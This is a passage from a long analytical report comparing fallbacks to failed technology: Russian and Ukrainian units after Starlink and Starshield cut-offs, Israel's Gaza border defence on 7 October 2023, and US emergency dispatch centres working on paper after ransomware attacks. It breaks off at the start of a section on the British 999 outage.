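| Field telephone | Speech between fixed positions | Tied to its wire | People pass on what they see |
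| Fibre-optic cable | Fast internet | Shells, drones and weather break it | Another machine link |
| Wi-Fi bridge | Internet, passed along a chain of antennas | Drones attack the antennas | Another machine link |
| Mobile networks in occupied regions | Internet where there is coverage | Jamming, exposed equipment | Another machine link |
| Yamal satellite dish | In practice, little more than text messages | Bulky, expensive, easily knocked out of line | Another machine link |

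A Ukrainian signals specialist told The Insider that the Russians opposite his sector had gone back to radios and wired telephones. Commanders who had watched their assault troops on live video now had to ask them where they were. Another Ukrainian expert said that almost "every trench" had previously shared the same picture of the battle, but now only higher headquarters had full internet access.

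The fallback was therefore slower. The delay affected attacks on moving targets most, because a truck may be gone by the time someone has described its position over the radio. One Ukrainian soldier told BBC News that getting ahead of Russian commands by even five or ten seconds would make a major difference at the front.

Radio was also easier to intercept. Another soldier said that once the Russians opposite him began using it, "it became easier to understand their actions." A Russian war correspondent complained that most command posts had no video feeds and kept in touch over equipment that the Ukrainians monitored.

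Equipment was scarce too. On some stretches of front only radios were left, mostly Chinese civilian models. Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops crowdfund radios as assault numbers drop by half* (2026) reports that one Russian Telegram channel appealed for 8.5 million roubles, about $110,000, to buy radios and radio bridges for the troops. Many Russian units seem to have started looking for a backup only after they needed one, whereas Ukraine's platoon leaders in the Donbas had kept a telephone ready in case signals failed.

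Soldiers also needed internet access to look up the beam code for pointing a Yamal dish at its satellite. One Russian channel suggested getting online through Starlink, the system the dishes were meant to replace, because a newly activated terminal provides an hour or two of free access.

Distance also limits Yamal. Its satellites are about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel from the ground to the satellite and back. A pilot's video would arrive that late, and his command would take as long to reach the drone. In the combined 0.48 seconds, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 13 m. With satellites 550 km up, the same two trips take less than a hundredth of a second.

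When some Russian soldiers tried to get Starlink back, Ukrainian activists posed as people who could re-register terminals. Soldiers sent them details of 2,425 terminals and about $5,000 in payments. Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of the terminals near the front, according to BBC News. Replacements for Starlink could also give positions away. Ukrainian drone crews hit Wi-Fi antennas, and a large satellite dish often marked a company or battalion command post.

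### How much the cut-off cost Russia

The cut-off clearly hurt Russian units, but the most quoted figures are weak evidence of how much. The Insider reported that Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. The average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually busy and the days that followed may have been ordinary.

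The timing does not fit well either. The speed limit on drones came before the busy day. The count had already fallen by 2 February, so the failure of the ground terminals on the evening of 4 February cannot have caused the drop.

Figures for 5 February fit the dates better. General Staff sources said that they had recorded 56 assaults by 4 p.m., and that the usual number by that time was 1.5 to 2 times higher, or 84 to 112. Assaults were therefore down by a third to a half. But the sources were unnamed, the figure covers only part of one day, and it comes from an army that had reason to present the cut-off as a success. Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, had reason to play it down when he said that the loss of terminals had not affected Russian drone units. Even pro-war Russian bloggers dismissed such statements as damage control.

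Opinions also differed on the Ukrainian side. A drone operator told BBC News that the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack, while another soldier said drone and artillery fire continued as before. Valentyn Prokopchenko of the 13th Khartiia Brigade said Russian actions were becoming less coordinated, but he saw "nothing substantial as of now".

AFP, using data from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, found that Ukraine had retaken 201 square kilometres from 11 to 15 February. The Insider also gives a more conservative estimate of 49 square kilometres. The Ukrainian army's spokesman in the south disputed reports of a major counteroffensive and said the aim was to keep Russian troops from digging in in the "grey zone", the land that neither side firmly holds. Much of the gap between the estimates may come from how analysts count this land. If analysts mark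 a village as Russian because a few soldiers have slipped into it, driving them out counts as retaking the village.

NATO officials linked the Ukrainian gains directly to the Starlink cut-off, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, and events elsewhere on the front suggest that those forces mattered. The terminals failed almost everywhere, yet in the same week Russian troops advanced towards Sloviansk and captured the key town of Shakhove, according to Wilk and Żochowski. A more plausible explanation than the cut-off alone is that it made Russian units slower to respond, and that Ukraine gained ground where it had troops ready to attack.

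In the same period, Russia also restricted Telegram, the messaging app that many of its soldiers used to coordinate. Soldiers who reached the internet through Yamal had to pay for a VPN, software that gets around such blocks, before they could use the app. Moscow may therefore have caused part of the confusion in February itself, and the two effects are hard to separate. Some Ukrainian soldiers also mentioned the weather and planned troop rotations.

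The evidence is best for long-range drone attacks, because a pilot cannot steer a distant drone without a connection, and runners and telephones cannot replace it. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had regularly published videos of strikes deep behind the Ukrainian front, posted none in the first days of February. The missing videos do not prove that the strikes stopped, but Ukrainian soldiers independently reported that the Molniya drones that had been hitting supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared.

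### Ukraine faces its own limits

In February 2026 an American engineer serving with an Azov battalion warned that Ukraine relied on Starlink too often and that "the shoe might be on the other foot soon enough". Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that on 14 October, drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection above 160 km/h. The limit fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again the day after. Sources told Western media that the Trump administration was behind the restrictions. SpaceX later told Ukraine that there were no restrictions and blamed a technical problem, but President Volodymyr Zelensky did not believe this.

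*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71% below the previous month's average. This figure has some of the same problems as the February counts, since it covers one day and only hits that the Ukrainian project Oko Gora could record. Other reports also suggest a drop. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night, and troops near Huliaipole cancelled some missions, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026).

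The Ukrainian pilots kept their link, so they fell back on using it in degraded mode. They tested how fast they could fly without losing the signal and adjusted their tactics, but slower drones were easier for Russian gun crews to shoot down. The restrictions ended on 24 October, but Zelensky announced on 12 November that they were back along the whole front. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, said in October that the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more.

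Air defence had less room to adapt. Ukraine uses interceptor drones to ram Russia's jet-powered attack drones, but a target that flies faster than the interceptor's speed limit escapes. Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War expected the limits to put more strain on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles, older methods that use a human pilot or gunner and do not depend on Starshield. But Ukraine was already short of air-defence missiles, so its fallback had the same weakness as the Russian one in February.

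A complete loss of the service would also make artillery fire slower and less accurate. With live drone video, one Ukrainian crew can open fire within three to five minutes of starting to observe a target. Without it, the crew would have to work from coordinates supplied by someone else, but it could still fire using manual methods much like those in the American gunnery manual.

Kuragina concludes that Ukraine has no full alternative to Starshield, and that the most realistic course is to combine several communication channels with drones that can fly themselves. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian units were already moving in this direction, mixing satellite and ground links and treating poor connections as normal. Using several channels protects units against a decision by one company, and self-flying drones depend less on communication, but neither brings back people who could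 do the work by hand.

### What Russia had rebuilt by autumn

Russia restored basic communications within days. By 9 February it had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its Yamal and Express satellites and was using mesh networks more, in which drones relay signals to one another, according to Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister. By Ukrainian estimates, rebuilding the chains of command would take up to six months.

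Replacing Starlink itself took longer. The Russian substitute is Rassvet, a network of low-orbit satellites run by Bureau 1440. Russia launched 16 in late March. By 31 July, 12 had reached their working altitude of 550 km, three were still climbing and one was lost, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Skylink rival Rassvet is operational over Ukraine* (2026). They covered Ukraine at least twice a day, for more than an hour each time. CEPA's *Ukraine Battles the Russian Satellite Menace* cites a lower estimate of up to 90 minutes. If there were only two periods of little more than an hour each, Russian troops had the network for less than a tenth of the day on either estimate.

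Ukraine's military intelligence recorded Russian forces using Rassvet satellites for "several hours" by the end of July, almost six months after the cut-off (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's defence intelligence says Russian forces used Rassvet satellites for "several hours"*). A second batch in July brought the total to 32, while Starlink has more than 10,000 (24 Канал, 2026, *Росія вже використовує аналог Starlink для військових операцій в Україні*).

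Reports from November are harder to reconcile. On 6 November Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). A week later the same agency said that none of 30 satellites had reached its planned orbit and that the project had problems with foreign components and user terminals (Murdoch 2026, *Russia's Starlink rival falls short*). Both statements could be true, because a satellite can reach its planned altitude without reaching its planned orbit, and can still pass over Ukraine for part of the day. But Ukraine has reason both to warn its allies about a threat and to show that Russia is struggling.

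The shortage of ground terminals may matter as much as the satellites. Gutterman concludes in *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground* that Moscow could wait years for a working replacement. Ukraine is also trying to slow the project, and in August it struck the Samara factory that makes the rockets for Rassvet launches.

Even so, Russia had put a third batch into orbit by early December (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*). Beskrestnov had given Ukraine six months to develop ways of jamming the network, and warned that time was running out.

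Russia has thus put its most ambitious effort into another machine link. Less is publicly known about whether its infantry kept the telephones and radio drills it used in February, or whether ordinary frontline troops have regained the shared view of the battlefield they lost. The drones are returning, however. On 3 December, Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* reported that Ukrainian intelligence had found satellite equipment in a Molniya, the type of drone that had vanished from the Dnipropetrovsk region ten months earlier.

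## Remote weapons and few soldiers at the Gaza border on 7 October 2023

Israel lost cameras and remote guns on the Gaza border in the first minutes of an attack led by Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled the Gaza Strip. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel did not expect the attack and had few soldiers nearby to take over, whereas the Ukrainian and Russian soldiers who lost their signals were already at war and expected attacks every day.

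### The barrier and the soldiers behind it

Israel declared a new border barrier complete in December 2021, according to DW's *Israel completes 'iron wall' along Gaza border* (2021). An underground wall contained sensors to detect tunnelling. The "smart fence" above ground was more than 6 m high, and the sea section had its own remote-controlled weapons, according to Ynet's *Israel announces completion of underground Gaza border barrier*.

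Towers along the fence carried cameras and machine guns. The army had used the system, called Roeh-Yoreh ("See-Shoot"), since 2008, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*. Human observers aimed and fired the guns. Connecticut Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes observers at Nahal Oz, a base a few hundred metres from the border, working around the clock in a windowless room and controlling a camera and gun a couple of miles away.

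The army planned to try out sensors, drones and remotely piloted trucks with machine guns on a 6 km stretch, and expected this to let it "reorganize troop configuration", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cross border attack tunnel discovered last month was deepest ever found*. The military's main inquiries, published in February 2025, found that confidence in the barrier led the army to post fewer soldiers on the border. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports this finding without giving the size of the cut. Israel's State Comptroller found that the army also reduced its forces around the West Bank fence in the years after it was built, although the fence was supposed to raise the alarm so that soldiers could arrive quickly.

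Sources differ on how many soldiers were on duty at the Gaza border that morning. Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave* gives 671 soldiers in 14 companies, with 14 tanks. The Jerusalem Post's *Timeline breaks down Hamas's October 7 invasion, Israel's delayed response to massacre* gives 767 soldiers and 13 tanks. Benn (2024), in *The West Bank occupation outweighed Israel's defense of the Gaza border*, counts 400 combat soldiers and a dozen tanks. His soldier count is probably lower because he leaves out support troops.

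The border is about 60 km long, so 671 soldiers come to about 11 per kilometre. Parts of the Ukrainian front have far fewer, but the soldiers there have minefields and drones and know that an attack may come at any time. The Israeli army's worst case for Gaza, according to Zitun, was an infiltration by about 70 attackers at two places, but about 5,500 people crossed through 114 openings on 7 October.

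That total exaggerates how outnumbered the soldiers were at the start. The Jerusalem Post's timeline lists 1,175 Hamas fighters in the first wave, 660 in the second and 435 in the third, or about 2,270 in all. The other attackers were much less organised. So in the first half hour there were fewer than two Hamas fighters for every Israeli soldier. But Hamas could choose where to fight, while the soldiers were spread along the whole border.

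### How the defence collapsed

The attack began at 6:29 a.m. with a barrage of rockets. Under its cover, dozens of drones dropped small explosives on the observation towers and gun positions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas and Hezbollah's drone warfare poses new threats to Israel's security* (2024). Hamas also attacked at least four communications towers, according to The New York Times' *How Hamas Attacked Israel's Communications Towers*. Footage that Hamas published shows a drone dropping an explosive on the generators at the foot of one tower.

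The table combines times from the military's inquiries, as Ynet and The Jerusalem Post reported them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:31 | An observer at Nahal Oz reports the first attackers before they breach the fence |
| 6:38 | The Gaza Division, which guards the border, raises its highest infiltration alert, assuming about 70 attackers |
| 7:08 | More than 40 attackers break through the defenders' line at the Nahal Oz base |
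| 7:30 | The high command knows of about 40% of the breaches |
| 8:45–9:45 | The first outside reinforcements reach parts of the northern and central border area |
| 9:23 | Attackers besiege the division's headquarters |
| About 10:30 | The air force begins heavy fire along the fence |
| 11:00–11:30 | Enough troops have arrived to stop the advance |
| 1:30 p.m. | The first reinforcements reach the Nahal Oz base |

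After the drone attacks, the observers could still see and communicate to some extent. At Nahal Oz they kept reporting by radio, and at 6:42 their commander gave all forces a full account of where the attackers and the Israeli units were, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. But there were hardly any soldiers to act on the reports. One observer tried to ask the nearby Paga outpost for mortar fire on a breach, but communication problems and fighting at Paga prevented it.

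According to a captured document, Hamas's plan required the attackers to disable Paga too, because its mortars supported Nahal Oz. The reliability formula for common-mode failure assumes that a shared cause is accidental, but an enemy who has studied the defences can cause such a failure deliberately by attacking the main system and its backup together.

The observers also had nobody to protect them. Their control room was the closest command post to Gaza, but the army had prepared it only for rocket and mortar fire. Attackers set fire to it at about noon, and most of the 22 soldiers sheltering there and in the next room died. In all, 53 soldiers died at the base and Hamas abducted 10.

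At the Yiftach outpost, further north, the observer Isabella Sanger got part of the system working again after colleagues told her that the attackers had knocked out all five remote guns. She knew the old system well and tested it. One camera still worked, so she fired a test round and then used the gun to kill attackers escaping in a stolen army vehicle, according to Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost*.

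### The headquarters and the reinforcements

Accounts disagree about when the division's headquarters at Re'im fell. In The Jerusalem Post's timeline, the division's commander, Brigadier General Avi Rosenfeld, lost control at 7:30, while Ynet puts the siege of the command centre at 9:23. The two outlets may be describing different stages of the same battle. The Times of Israel reports that soldiers in the base drove off most of the attackers while Rosenfeld stayed locked in the command centre and tried to direct fighting along the entire border. The division could no longer command, though it still held some of its building. The military's own report, quoted in the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*, describes the division as "effectively defeated for several hours".

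Rosenfeld's superiors kept relying on him for information because it did not occur to them that his headquarters might have lost track of the battle, The Jerusalem Post reports. He asked the air force for help only at 9:47. His superiors knew of about 60% of the incidents by 10:00 and 85% by 11:30, when many attackers and hostages were already back in Gaza. The military had no prepared way to learn what was happening once the division stopped reporting reliably, although civilians in the villages were calling for help by phone all morning. The local security team in Be'eri, a village where the attackers killed more than 100 people, had described the fighting since early morning, but the army did not clearly understand the situation there until the afternoon, according to The Times of Israel's *For first 7 hours, residents fought terrorists almost alone*.

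The Irish Times' *Investigation* (2023) reported that military headquarters sent its first deployment instructions at 7:43. According to the military's later inquiry, the first orders came much earlier, and headquarters was sending all available reserve ground forces south by about 6:52. The inquiry had recordings from the command post, so its times for the orders are probably more reliable. But soldiers still had to reach the border, and the early orders did little to help villages where they didn't arrive until the afternoon.

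The reserves were far away or unready. One of the division's emergency reserve battalions was training in the Golan Heights, at the other end of the country. The first dedicated team for planning air strikes did not start work until 8:30 because its members were reservists who were still at home. Hamas had also seized road junctions, a situation the army had never practised for. Attackers killed many reinforcements on the way, and others took detours without headquarters noticing. No troops reached Nir Oz, a southern village, until the attackers had left.

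Some troops arrived early enough to help. According to Ynet, units from the division on the Egyptian border reached the southern end of the Gaza border at 7:30, and a team of women tank operators there stopped two Hamas battalions from seizing villages.

### Why so few soldiers were ready

Technology is one of several explanations supported by evidence. The main evidence for blaming it is the finding that the barrier gave the army a false sense of security. The Center for Israel Education also lists overreliance on technological surveillance among the February 2025 findings. Major General Roni Numa, who is leading a separate inquiry into how the army handled Hamas's invasion plan, made a similar criticism of intelligence work in July 2026. He said some people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understand Arabic and the local culture, according to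 Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

Mistaken intelligence explains more. The army believed that Hamas did not want a large war and could not start one without warning. It had held Hamas's invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", for years. In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations based on the plan, but nothing happened. If Hamas could have sent only 70 attackers, 671 soldiers and a base with one sentry would have been enough. In November 2025 a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman, which had reviewed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials, named six main causes. According to Israel National News, they include the false picture of Hamas, poor intelligence, neglect of the Jericho Wall plan and a flawed organisational culture. Technology is not listed among the six, although overconfidence in the barrier could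 be part of several.

Benn counts 21 or 22 battalions in the West Bank on 7 October, while Ynet puts the force on the Gaza border at four. A Kan News reporter said that two commando companies, with more than 100 soldiers, had moved from the Gaza area to the West Bank two days before the attack. JNS's *IDF did not divert troops to Judea and Samaria before Oct. 7* reports that an internal military document denied that troops had been redeployed from the border. This disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the companies were a standby reserve and could leave without reducing the number of soldiers on routine border duty. But the border lacked such a mobile reserve on the morning of the attack.

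Leave made the shortage of soldiers worse, because the attack came on a Saturday that was also a Jewish holiday. At Nahal Oz, 162 soldiers were present, about half the weekday number, under a policy based on the assumption that attackers would strike only on weekdays.

The observers at Nahal Oz "clearly warned about the threat" before the war, according to Ynet, but the inquiry into the base did not examine their warnings or how commanders responded. The February 2025 inquiries claimed that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, yet they also listed at least ten warning signs over two years. The Turgeman panel later concluded, more convincingly, that units had collected high-quality information that could have led to an alert if the army had analysed it properly. Keeping human observers therefore did not help when their commanders had already decided that an attack was implausible.

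The institutions that assign blame for the attack have their own reputations to protect. The military investigated itself, and the domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, blamed the government's policy of buying calm with Hamas. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office responded by attacking the agency's chief, according to Michigan Public (2025). Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack, and that critics of the government warned that evidence was likely to disappear.

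### Whether more soldiers would have held the border

The local battles are better evidence than the totals, because in several of them the two sides were close in number. Nahal Oz had 81 combat soldiers against a first wave of 65 attackers. But only one soldier was guarding the base's perimeter, the machine guns were locked in storage, and the standby unit was an officer and three soldiers. At another base, about 35 attackers pinned down 33 armed soldiers for hours after most of the soldiers had gone into shelters, according to Ynet's *IDF base captured for hours*. At Zikim, on the coast, soldiers outnumbered the attackers but retreated, and the attackers went on to kill 17 people, according to The Jerusalem Post.

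More soldiers with the same habits might therefore have changed little. The army used to have everyone at a border post wake before dawn and take up defensive positions. By 2023, only the command posts and standby platoons at Nahal Oz did so. An officer there shouted "purple rain", an old code telling soldiers to man their positions because shelling might precede a ground assault. Soldiers were laughing in a bomb shelter at the time, and nobody had taught them what the code meant.

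The army had trained for smaller attacks, and a brigade drill four months earlier had included a platoon-sized raid on Paga. According to Ben Kimon (2026), in *IDF probe*, the inquiry into Paga, which the army presented to bereaved families in September 2026, found that the troops there had not trained adequately for a large raid. They were awake and carried out the dawn procedure that morning, but this was not enough without weapons, prepared positions and outside help. The outpost fell after hours of fighting with a severe shortage of weapons, and 18 soldiers died in the area.

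The attack is good evidence that a small force cannot replace remote weapons if it is unready and its reserves are hours away. But it is hard to infer from it how many soldiers would have been enough, or how much the remote guns would have helped had they survived, because troop numbers, readiness, intelligence and equipment all fell short on the same morning. There is also no similar attack on a better-manned border to compare it with.

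Israel has since moved its defence forward. By July 2026 the army held about 1,220 square kilometres of enemy territory, according to Israel National News. It has also planned dozens of See-Shoot guns for the West Bank. The government is cutting reservists on duty from 60,000 to 40,000 in 2026. The cut leaves local civilian response teams with more of the gate guarding and standby duty in communities 4 to 7 km from Gaza, according to JNS's *Concern at reduced IDF presence near Gaza Strip*. Security coordinators in those communities object.

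## How police and emergency dispatchers work on paper when computers fail

Computers at police and ambulance dispatch centres fail in peacetime, and the centres must stay open during repairs. Most rely on **computer-aided dispatch (CAD)**, software that records emergency calls, ranks them and assigns units. When it fails, staff go back to writing on paper and talking over the radio.

### One call, with the software and without it

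Suppose a woman in the United States dials 911 because a man is trying to break in through her back door. Her phone number and approximate location appear on the call taker's screen. The call taker types a short description and selects the type of incident, and the software places the call above an earlier noise complaint. A dispatcher, usually a different person, can read the entry while the call taker is still talking to the woman.

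The dispatcher's screen also shows which patrol cars are free and where they are. She picks the closest, and the address appears on the computer in the car. On the way, the officers can look up earlier incidents at the house. If they stop the man, they can check his name for arrest warrants. The software logs the time of each step. According to StateScoop's *Cyberattack downs emergency dispatch system in Bucks County, Pennsylvania*, the US Department of Homeland Security says this kind of software ranks and records calls, shows where responders are, and sends them out.

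When the software fails, the call taker writes the address, phone number, problem and time on a card, which she or a runner takes to the dispatcher. The dispatcher sorts the cards by urgency. She looks for a free car on a status board, such as a whiteboard with a row for each car, and if the board is out of date, she asks over the radio who is nearby. She reads out the address, the officer repeats it, and she marks the car as busy.

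| Step | With the software | On paper | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the caller | Location arrives with the call | The same if the phone system still sends it, otherwise by asking | Time, and some callers who cannot speak or do not know where they are |
| Rank the call | Software sorts by type of incident | Dispatcher sorts cards | Consistent ranking, and an easy way to spot two calls about one crash |
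| Choose a car | Live list or map of units | Status board and radio | Current positions |
| Send the car | Text on the car's computer | Voice | Written details and radio time, since only one person can talk on a channel at once |
| Check a name or number plate | Officers search from the car | Radio request to someone with access | Speed, and the history of the address |
| Keep a record | Automatic | Cards that staff type in later | Exact times and a searchable file |

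### Why paper takes more people

Writing and passing on a card adds only a little time to each call, but a busy centre has little time to spare. The average number of call takers who are busy at any moment is:

busy call takers ≈ calls per hour × minutes per call ÷ 60

If a centre has five call takers and gets 90 two-minute calls an hour, three of the five are busy on average. By the Erlang C formula, which engineers use to plan telephone centres, the average wait for an answer is about 14 seconds. If working on paper adds one minute to each call, an average of 4.5 call takers are busy and the wait rises to more than four and a half minutes. Adding two call takers brings it back down to about 16 seconds.

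These illustrative numbers assume that calls arrive at random and that callers never hang up while waiting. Still, they show why a centre that copes easily when its computers work may need 50% more staff when they fail.

Suffolk County, on Long Island in New York State, had to borrow staff after hackers attacked the county government's computers on 8 September 2022. Police Commissioner Rodney Harrison said his staff had returned to "our old system", writing down each call and handing the information to the dispatcher. Two weeks later they were still using it, and the New York City police were lending five call operators per shift, according to Police Magazine's *Long Island Agency Asks NYPD for Help After Cyber Attack* (2022).

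Officers on patrol also could not use their car computers for background checks and had to radio the state police or highway patrol instead, according to Police Magazine's *NY Police Department and 911 Still Disrupted by Hackers* (2022). Each check therefore took up a second person's time and a radio channel.

A county legislative committee later concluded that Suffolk had been ill-prepared and needed a recovery plan, according to Newsday. The law firm Pillsbury, whose lawyers wrote the committee's report, puts the cost of remediation at more than $25 million.

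### Dallas and Bucks County

Dallas suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. The city discovered it on 3 May 2023, when printers on its network reportedly began printing ransom notes. Call takers wrote down the details of calls by hand and dispatchers read them out over the radio, according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Police "Significantly Impacted" by Ransomware Attack* (2023).

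The city gave conflicting accounts of how long this lasted. In one, it said that backup measures kept the service going until systems came back on 6 May, according to American City & County's *One month after ransomware attack, Dallas reports 90% of its network*. But in an 8 May update, which Dissent (2023) reposted in *City of Dallas update on ransomware attack recovery efforts*, the city said that staff were still dispatching by phone and radio. Technicians were testing the server that routes calls and 1,900 mobile devices, including 1,600 police devices. The earlier date may therefore refer to only part of the system. The city set aside $8.5 million for the response and recovery, according to GovTech.

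Bucks County, near Philadelphia, lost its dispatch software on 21 January 2024. It had renovated its emergency centre and upgraded security there the year before, according to WHYY's *Cybersecurity incident impacting Bucks County’s emergency communication system*. The phones and radios still worked, so dispatchers wrote calls down on paper and passed them on by radio. Core functions and access to the national and state crime databases returned after nine days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County’s 911 computer system partially restored after ransomware attack* (2024).

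Bucks County refused to pay the ransom, and its staff took nine days to rebuild a system that had taken two years to build, according to Insurance Journal's *Bucks County Refused to Pay Ransom to Restore Systems After Cyberattack* (2024). Commissioner Gene DiGirolamo told New Jersey 101.5 that the outage was "scary", especially at the beginning.

Losing the records can also stop police work unrelated to emergency calls. In Curry County, Oregon, a 2023 cyberattack left the phones and radios working, but officers could not check warrants or number plates or book people into the county jail. Pseftis, in *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident*, cites this case to argue that police chiefs should decide in advance which services must continue and who may order the switch to paper.

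### When a neighbour is the backup

Paper is only one kind of fallback, and several American police forces this year relied more on other agencies. In Murray County, Georgia, officials disconnected the county servers that ran police reports and dispatch after a cyberattack. Officers in Chatsworth wrote reports by hand and tracked calls with spreadsheets, and the Georgia State Patrol helped investigate crashes, according to Hoodline's *Cyberattack Throws Chatsworth Cops Back to the ’80s* (2026). The article is an AI-assisted summary of local reporting, so it is weak evidence for the details. If it is right, part of the fallback still needed computers. For example, officers checked vehicle registrations on a state website, which required internet access.

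Suisun City, in Solano County, northern California, shut down its entire network after malware infected it on 7 August 2026. Police and fire crews continued to receive 911 calls through the county's dispatch centre, according to SC Media's *Suisun City, Calif. grapples with cyber incident amid rise in attacks* (2026). *Suisun City returns to regular operations weeks after disruptive malware attack* (Jones, 2026) reports that the city declared a state of emergency and took more than a month to return to regular operations. That period covers the whole city government, so dispatch may have recovered sooner.

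In October 2026 the Oakland police dispatch system froze and displayed an error message, and the communications centre also lost its phone lines and internet, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026). Paper cards could not have fixed this common-mode failure because the calls were not arriving. Harris (2026), in *Calif. Police Department Restricts Responses After 911, Dispatch Systems Go Down*, reported that the police moved 911 calls to the county sheriff and restricted which calls officers responded to.

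During an outage, a neighbouring agency can help only if it does not depend on the same system. Vermont took its shared records and dispatch system, Valcour, offline on 17 November 2026 after learning of a security threat the night before. The system serves nearly all of the state's law enforcement and many fire and ambulance services, according to *Vt. takes state records management and dispatch system offline after security incident* (Putman, 2026), so a Vermont police department could not ask the next town to look up a record in Valcour. The 911 phone service was unaffected, according to *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (DysruptionHub, 2026).

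The state hopes to have a temporary digital system by the end of the year and to train staff on it in January, according to *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* (Solsaa, 2026). One option is the system that Valcour replaced. If the plan holds, departments will have worked without their normal software for more than six weeks.

### Nobody has published response times

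Officials mostly say that their services coped.

| Place | Time without normal dispatch software | Reported effect on service |
|---|---|---|
| Suffolk County, 2022 | More than two weeks | Operations not back to normal after two weeks |
| Dallas, 2023 | About three days to a week | Response times "not impacted", a police spokesperson said on the second day |
| Bucks County, 2024 | Nine days | No calls missed, according to the county |
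| Murray County, 2026 | No end date reported | Slower vehicle checks and accident reports |
| Suisun City, 2026 | Unclear, within a recovery of more than a month | Police and firefighters kept responding |
| Vermont, 2026 | Since 17 November, still out in early December | No slower but less informed, according to one police chief |

No one has published measured response times or counts of people harmed by delays for any of these outages. The claims that nothing slowed down come from officials who had reason to reassure the public, and Dallas officials made theirs before the outage ended.

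The best evidence on the Vermont outage comes from Jeremy Evans, the police chief in Brattleboro. He told Solsaa that officers arrive as quickly as before but know less about the situation and the people involved, which makes the job more dangerous. Unchanged arrival times are plausible in a small town, where few calls compete for the same dispatcher, but less likely in a large city on a busy night, when cards pile up.

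Response times during an outage are also hard to study. Dispatch software normally records when each call arrived, when a car left and when it reached the address. When the software fails, a researcher would have to reconstruct those times from handwritten cards and radio recordings.

### Figures from a vendor's alliance

The most detailed statistics come from the Public Safety Threat Alliance, run by Motorola Solutions. The company sells radios, dispatch-centre software and security services, so it benefits when police chiefs worry about attacks. The alliance published its 2024 figures in a joint report with MS-ISAC, a programme of the non-profit Center for Internet Security that shares warnings among state and local governments.

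MS-ISAC and Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Persistent disruptive cyber activity impacting U.S. public safety mission-critical services* (2025) counts 18 attacks that affected American dispatch software in 2024, twice as many as the year before. Outages lasted 15 days on average, but only seven when defenders shut the system down themselves. Shutting down early probably helps, though defenders who managed it may also have faced milder attacks. Some outages lasted six weeks, according to Kaine's (2025) post about the figures on Motorola's blog.

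In 83% of the 2024 cases, the trouble began on a city or police network or spread from an attack on one. Mistakes in offices that don't handle emergencies can therefore disrupt dispatch centres. In August 2024, for example, attackers broke into a mayor's personal email account and from there reached the city's network and then the county's dispatch system. Officers and dispatchers had to use "paper and walkie-talkies".

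Motorola Solutions' *Protecting the Frontline* reports 382 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 328 in 2024, but data breaches and attacks that flood websites with traffic account for most of the increase. Dispatch software accounted for 66% of the incidents that affected mission-critical technology, a category that also includes radio and 911 call answering. The share was about the same in the American data for 2024, at 18 of 27, if the counts for the three kinds of system are added together.

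Attacks on emergency call handling rose from about five in 2024 (one every 74 days) to about six in 2025 (one every 60 days), according to Motorola Solutions' *Cyber Risks to 911*. The report calls this increase significant, but a difference of one attack a year could easily be chance. The outages lasted from one week to 25 days.

The alliance has observed that pen and paper is slower than software and leaves out important context. The Vermont chief's description agrees about context but not about speed, and the alliance gives no measurements either. The alliance also notes that outages can coincide with a surge in calls. Three of the four dispatch disruptions it recorded in Florida in 2024 happened in August and September, when two hurricanes struck the coast.

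### The British 999 failure

In Britain, the staff responsible failed to switch to a backup system that was ready. BT, a telecommunications company, answers all calls to 999, the British emergency number. Its call handlers ask which service the caller needs, screen out about 30% of calls as misdials, repeats or nuisance calls, and pass the rest to one of 144 police, fire, ambulance and coastguard control rooms. The caller's number and location go with the call automatically.

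BT ran the UK's emergency call service on three clusters of servers, each able to carry all the traffic, and had a separate backup platform. On 25 June 2023, calls began to drop. The times in the table come from the UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024) and BT Group's review.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:24 | Calls start to cut off as BT transfers them to control rooms |
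| 07:02 | BT raises an internal incident |
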